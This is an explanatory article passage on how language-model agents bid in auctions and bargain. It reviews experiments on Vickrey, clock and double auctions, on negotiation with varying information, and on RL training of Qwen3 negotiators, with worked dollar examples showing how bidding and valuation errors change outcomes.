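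When values were private, GPT-5 mini, which spends extra computation on each decision, bid almost exactly in line with auction theory. In the first-price auctions, that meant bidding about two-thirds of its value.

The same model did much worse in common-value auctions, where bidders have only a noisy estimate of what the item is worth and must correct for the winner's curse. Its error was 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules, although each figure is based on only 30 bids. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures for common values come from reported profits instead of bids.

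GPT-5 mini also failed the clock auction. In every run, it immediately gave the dominant strategy but never finished answering the questions at each price, so Shah and colleagues had no bids to record. An auction program that waits for an answer at each price would have had to treat the model as absent.

Shah and colleagues also built a marketplace modelled on eBay, in which each bidder can raise its maximum bid over several periods. When the auction had a fixed end, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, compared with only 7% when a late bid extended the auction. People show the same pattern on real auction sites. A bidder who waits until the last moment leaves rivals no time to respond, which helps only if some rivals have not yet bid up to their true values.

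### What a wrong bid costs

In the cluster example, the hour is worth $90 to the forecaster, $65 to the studio and $40 to the lab, and the operator uses a Vickrey auction. Suppose all three agents bid 88% of their values, GPT-4o's average. Their bids are about $79, $57 and $35. The forecaster still wins but pays $57 instead of $65, so the operator loses about $8 and no agent is worse off.

Now suppose that only the forecaster's agent mistakes the auction for a first-price one, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. It bids $60 and loses to the studio's honest bid of $65. The forecaster's owner misses a gain of $25, and the hour goes to a user who values it $25 less. Mistakes are therefore most harmful when agents run on different models, because an error by one agent can change the winner, while a uniform error leaves the order of the bids intact. Albayaydh and Zhao found perfect efficiency in their A2A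 auctions, but that result depended on values that were far apart.

In both cases, the studio's best bid is still $65. A dominant strategy protects an agent that bids well from other bidders' errors, but it doesn't protect an owner from its own agent's errors. The operator cannot detect these errors, because a mistaken bid of $60 looks the same as an honest bid from somebody who values the hour at $60. If the operator uses past bids to set its reserve price, it will misjudge how much bidders value the hour.

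### Bargaining with exact knowledge of the other side

The Zeuthen strategy needs more information than a Vickrey bid, since each agent has to know what every deal is worth to the other side. The agents' owners have good reasons to keep this private. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who would like to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away. If the seller's agent also knew that figure, it could ask for almost $1,000.

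The experiments covered ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in three kinds of market, and in each market they varied how much the agents knew about one another. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also had a rough signal, such as the order in which the other side ranked the goods. At the highest, it knew everyone's exact values. The agents were always instructed to maximise their own gain, and all the agents in a market usually ran on the same model.

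One market was a double auction, a larger version of the Chatterjee and Samuelson game. Three buyers and three sellers simultaneously named one final price each. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest request, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until the first pair in which the buyer's price was lower than the seller's. At the middle level, the traders learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost.

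| Model | Share of possible gains, rankings known | Share of possible gains, exact values known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

More knowledge led to fewer trades. The agents' prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 these pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. But sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers offered less in nine. Suppose a buyer values the item at $90 and the seller's cost is $50. A buyer that knows the cost may offer $60, and a seller that knows the value may ask for $80. They don't trade, so they lose a possible gain of $40.

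This is a coordination problem. If both agents name the same price between $50 and $90, neither can do better by changing it, so every price in that range is a possible equilibrium. Agents that know the exact values know how much they can gain, but not which price the other side has in mind. Exact knowledge did the most damage in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large gain, because agents there had the most room to make conflicting demands. It also lowered the gains when agents ran on different models, by 5 to 15 percentage points in each of the six pairings of four models.

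Players using the Zeuthen strategy would have solved this problem with the same information. With exact values, the deal with the highest Nash product is a sale at $70, and the rules determine when each side moves towards it over the several rounds of the monotonic concession protocol. The double auction has one round, and the prompt gave the models no rule for choosing between the possible prices.

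### Several rounds of offers

Erdogan and colleagues also let one buyer and one seller alternate offers, and here the agents had time to converge. They scored each outcome by its Nash product, scaled so that an equal split counts as 1 and no agreement as 0. If the seller's cost is $50 and the buyer's value is $90, a sale at $70 scores 1, one at $80 scores 0.75, and one at $88 scores 0.19. Two Zeuthen players who knew both the cost and the value would score 1 every time.

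With six messages, knowing the exact values rather than only whether a deal was possible raised the average scores of seven models and lowered those of three. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17, about what a 95–5 split would earn. Yet Grok 4.7's agents reached agreement every time with exact values, up from 80%. The total gain from a sale does not depend on the price, so they wasted less of it than before but divided it far less evenly.

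The low score does not necessarily mean bad play. Whoever starts sends the first, third and fifth messages, and the sixth can only accept or refuse, so the starter makes the last offer. A purely selfish agent should accept any gain at that point, and a starter that knows this can hold out for nearly everything. As the seller, Grok 4.7 took 98.7% of the gain when it moved first and 17.4% when the buyer did. Its agents came close to what game theory predicts for this protocol, which has a fixed end and no penalty for delay. Models with more even splits, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0.92 among its agreements after six messages, acted more like Zeuthen's bargainers than Rubinstein's.

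This advantage is clearest when there are only two messages, one offer and one reply. GPT-5.1 sellers with exact knowledge kept 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it.

In the third market, two agents each had a stock of goods to trade. With two goods, knowing which one the other side preferred was generally enough to find a good exchange, and exact values mostly helped the agents compete for a larger share of the gains. In one example, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents who knew each other's rankings swapped two units for two and achieved the highest possible total. When they knew the exact values, one of them gave up a single unit for two, and the total fell to 75% of the maximum. GPT-6 Sol's average total fell from 97.7% of the maximum with rankings to 90.8% with exact values. In markets where the responding agent had more scope to demand a larger share, exact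 values raised its gain by 11 percentage points of the maximum and lowered the other agent's by 22.5.

The effect varied by model, however. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6% overall, despite the example, and GPT-6 Luna rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. With ten goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models, because there were too many possible exchanges to find a good one from a ranking alone. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% with ten goods.

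Erdogan and colleagues got nearly the best possible results by giving a mediator both agents' exact values. The mediator proposed the exchange with the largest total gain, which the agents could accept or refuse. An advantage of this method is that the agents never see one another's values. But the experiment did not test whether agents would report their own values honestly, and they would have a reason to misreport them, as the two warehouse firms did.

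The markets were also small, artificial and chosen to show particular conflicts. The reported margins of error reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answer varies when it is given the same market twice.

### Bargaining with private limits

In most real negotiations, neither side knows the other's limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) set up 15,000 negotiations of this kind between five leading models, with each model playing buyer and seller against every model. Both sides could see a description of the item and its past prices, but each knew only its own limit. In some cases, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right outcome was no deal.

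The models made offers through a fixed set of commands and sent ordinary messages separately, which made binding offers easy to identify. In experiments where agents only chat, researchers often cannot tell whether a price is a binding offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market.

Zeuthen's rule does not work in this setting because an agent cannot calculate the other side's willingness to risk conflict. The agent has to learn about the other side from the responses it gets.

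The model that did best opened with extreme offers and then conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the gains and also closed the most deals. Suppose, for example, that a seller's cost is $50 and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $70 or $100. If the seller asks for $65, it earns $15 from either buyer. If it asks for $95 first and drops to $65 after a refusal, it earns $45 from the buyer with the higher limit and $15 from the other, or $30 on average. This works only if the buyer with the higher limit does not wait for the lower price, as a patient buyer might. Patience was another feature of the successful models.

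A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer, getting the smallest share of the gains and the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues observed these styles rather than assigning them, and a stronger model may both bargain harder and judge better when to close. The comparison therefore does not prove that an owner would gain by telling a weak model to open aggressively. Weak models did well mainly on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide enough to make up for their errors.

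Some of the leading models also accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal, and failed to walk away when no worthwhile deal existed. Erdogan and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of negotiations when it was given only its own limit, but never did so when it was given the exact values. In the bargaining theory of the earlier sections, the protocol rules out such deals by requiring individual rationality. In these experiments, individual rationality depends on whether the model heeds its limit. An owner could enforce it with a few lines of code that reject any price beyond the limit, which is easy when offers arrive as commands.

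### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues then tried to improve two smaller open models, the versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first trained both to imitate recorded negotiations in which models played against themselves. Next, they used reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent, a leading model. The method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same negotiation and strengthens the behaviour that led to the better ones.

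Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gains that the models won, but it made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but reduced that share somewhat. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance, so a model had a reason to reach agreement whether or not its owner would want the deal. They suggest an explicit penalty for loss-making deals, more varied opponents, and a schedule that teaches a model to respect its limit before it learns to maximise its gain.

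One effect of imitation carried over to opponents the models had not met in training. Their share of the gains became more even across cheap and expensive items. This suggests that the models had learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value rather than just memorising prices.

Theory treats an agent's utility as given. In this training, the reward replaces the owner's utility, so if the two differ, the agent bargains for something other than what its owner wants.

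### Agents that do not know their owners well

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bargained for real owners, who stated their preferences in an interview instead of a table of values. Claude asked each participant what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and in what style their agent should negotiate, and the answers became the agent's instructions. The agents traded in four parallel markets. In two of them, every agent ran on an Opus model; the other two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku. About seventy employees took part, and according to Erdogan and colleagues, their agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

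Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent for each employee then made pitches to the others and haggled with them, so that everyone would go home with a book they would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books themselves so Anthropic could check how accurately the agents judged their tastes.

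On average, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is, but random guessing would match on 50%. The agents traded well once the market opened, and its shortfall was mostly due to what they did not know about their owners.

Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model behind an agent affected its negotiating results more than the instructions did. An owner with a weaker model therefore cannot expect to make up the difference with a better prompt, which is the inequality Tomašev and colleagues fear. A better model also does not compensate for a poor interview.

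Incentive rules cannot fix this kind of error. Suppose the forecaster's agent concludes from a short chat that the cluster hour is worth $60 to its owner, when it is worth $90. In a Vickrey auction the agent bids $60, and the studio gets the hour. The loss is the same $25 as when the agent misread the rules, even though this agent understood them and followed its dominant strategy. In the theorem, "truthful" means that the agent bids the value it believes, and a strategy-proof rule gives it no incentive to get that value right.

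A clock auction can reduce the damage because the agent can check with its owner when the price reaches $60, as in Parkes's flight example.

Zeuthen bargaining is more vulnerable to valuation errors, because an agent's mistake about one deal can change which deal both sides reach. In the warehouse talks, agents with correct values agree on contract b, which saves agent 1's firm $8,000 a year and agent 2's firm $5,000. Contract a would save them $10,000 and $2,000. Suppose agent 2 mistakenly believes that a would save its firm $4,500 and reports this in good faith. The product of the two firms' savings, in thousands of dollars, rises from 20 to 45 for a, above the 40 for b, so the agents sign a. Agent 2's firm then saves $3,000 a year less than under b and agent 1's firm saves $2,000 more, even though every concession in the record of the talks follows the rules.
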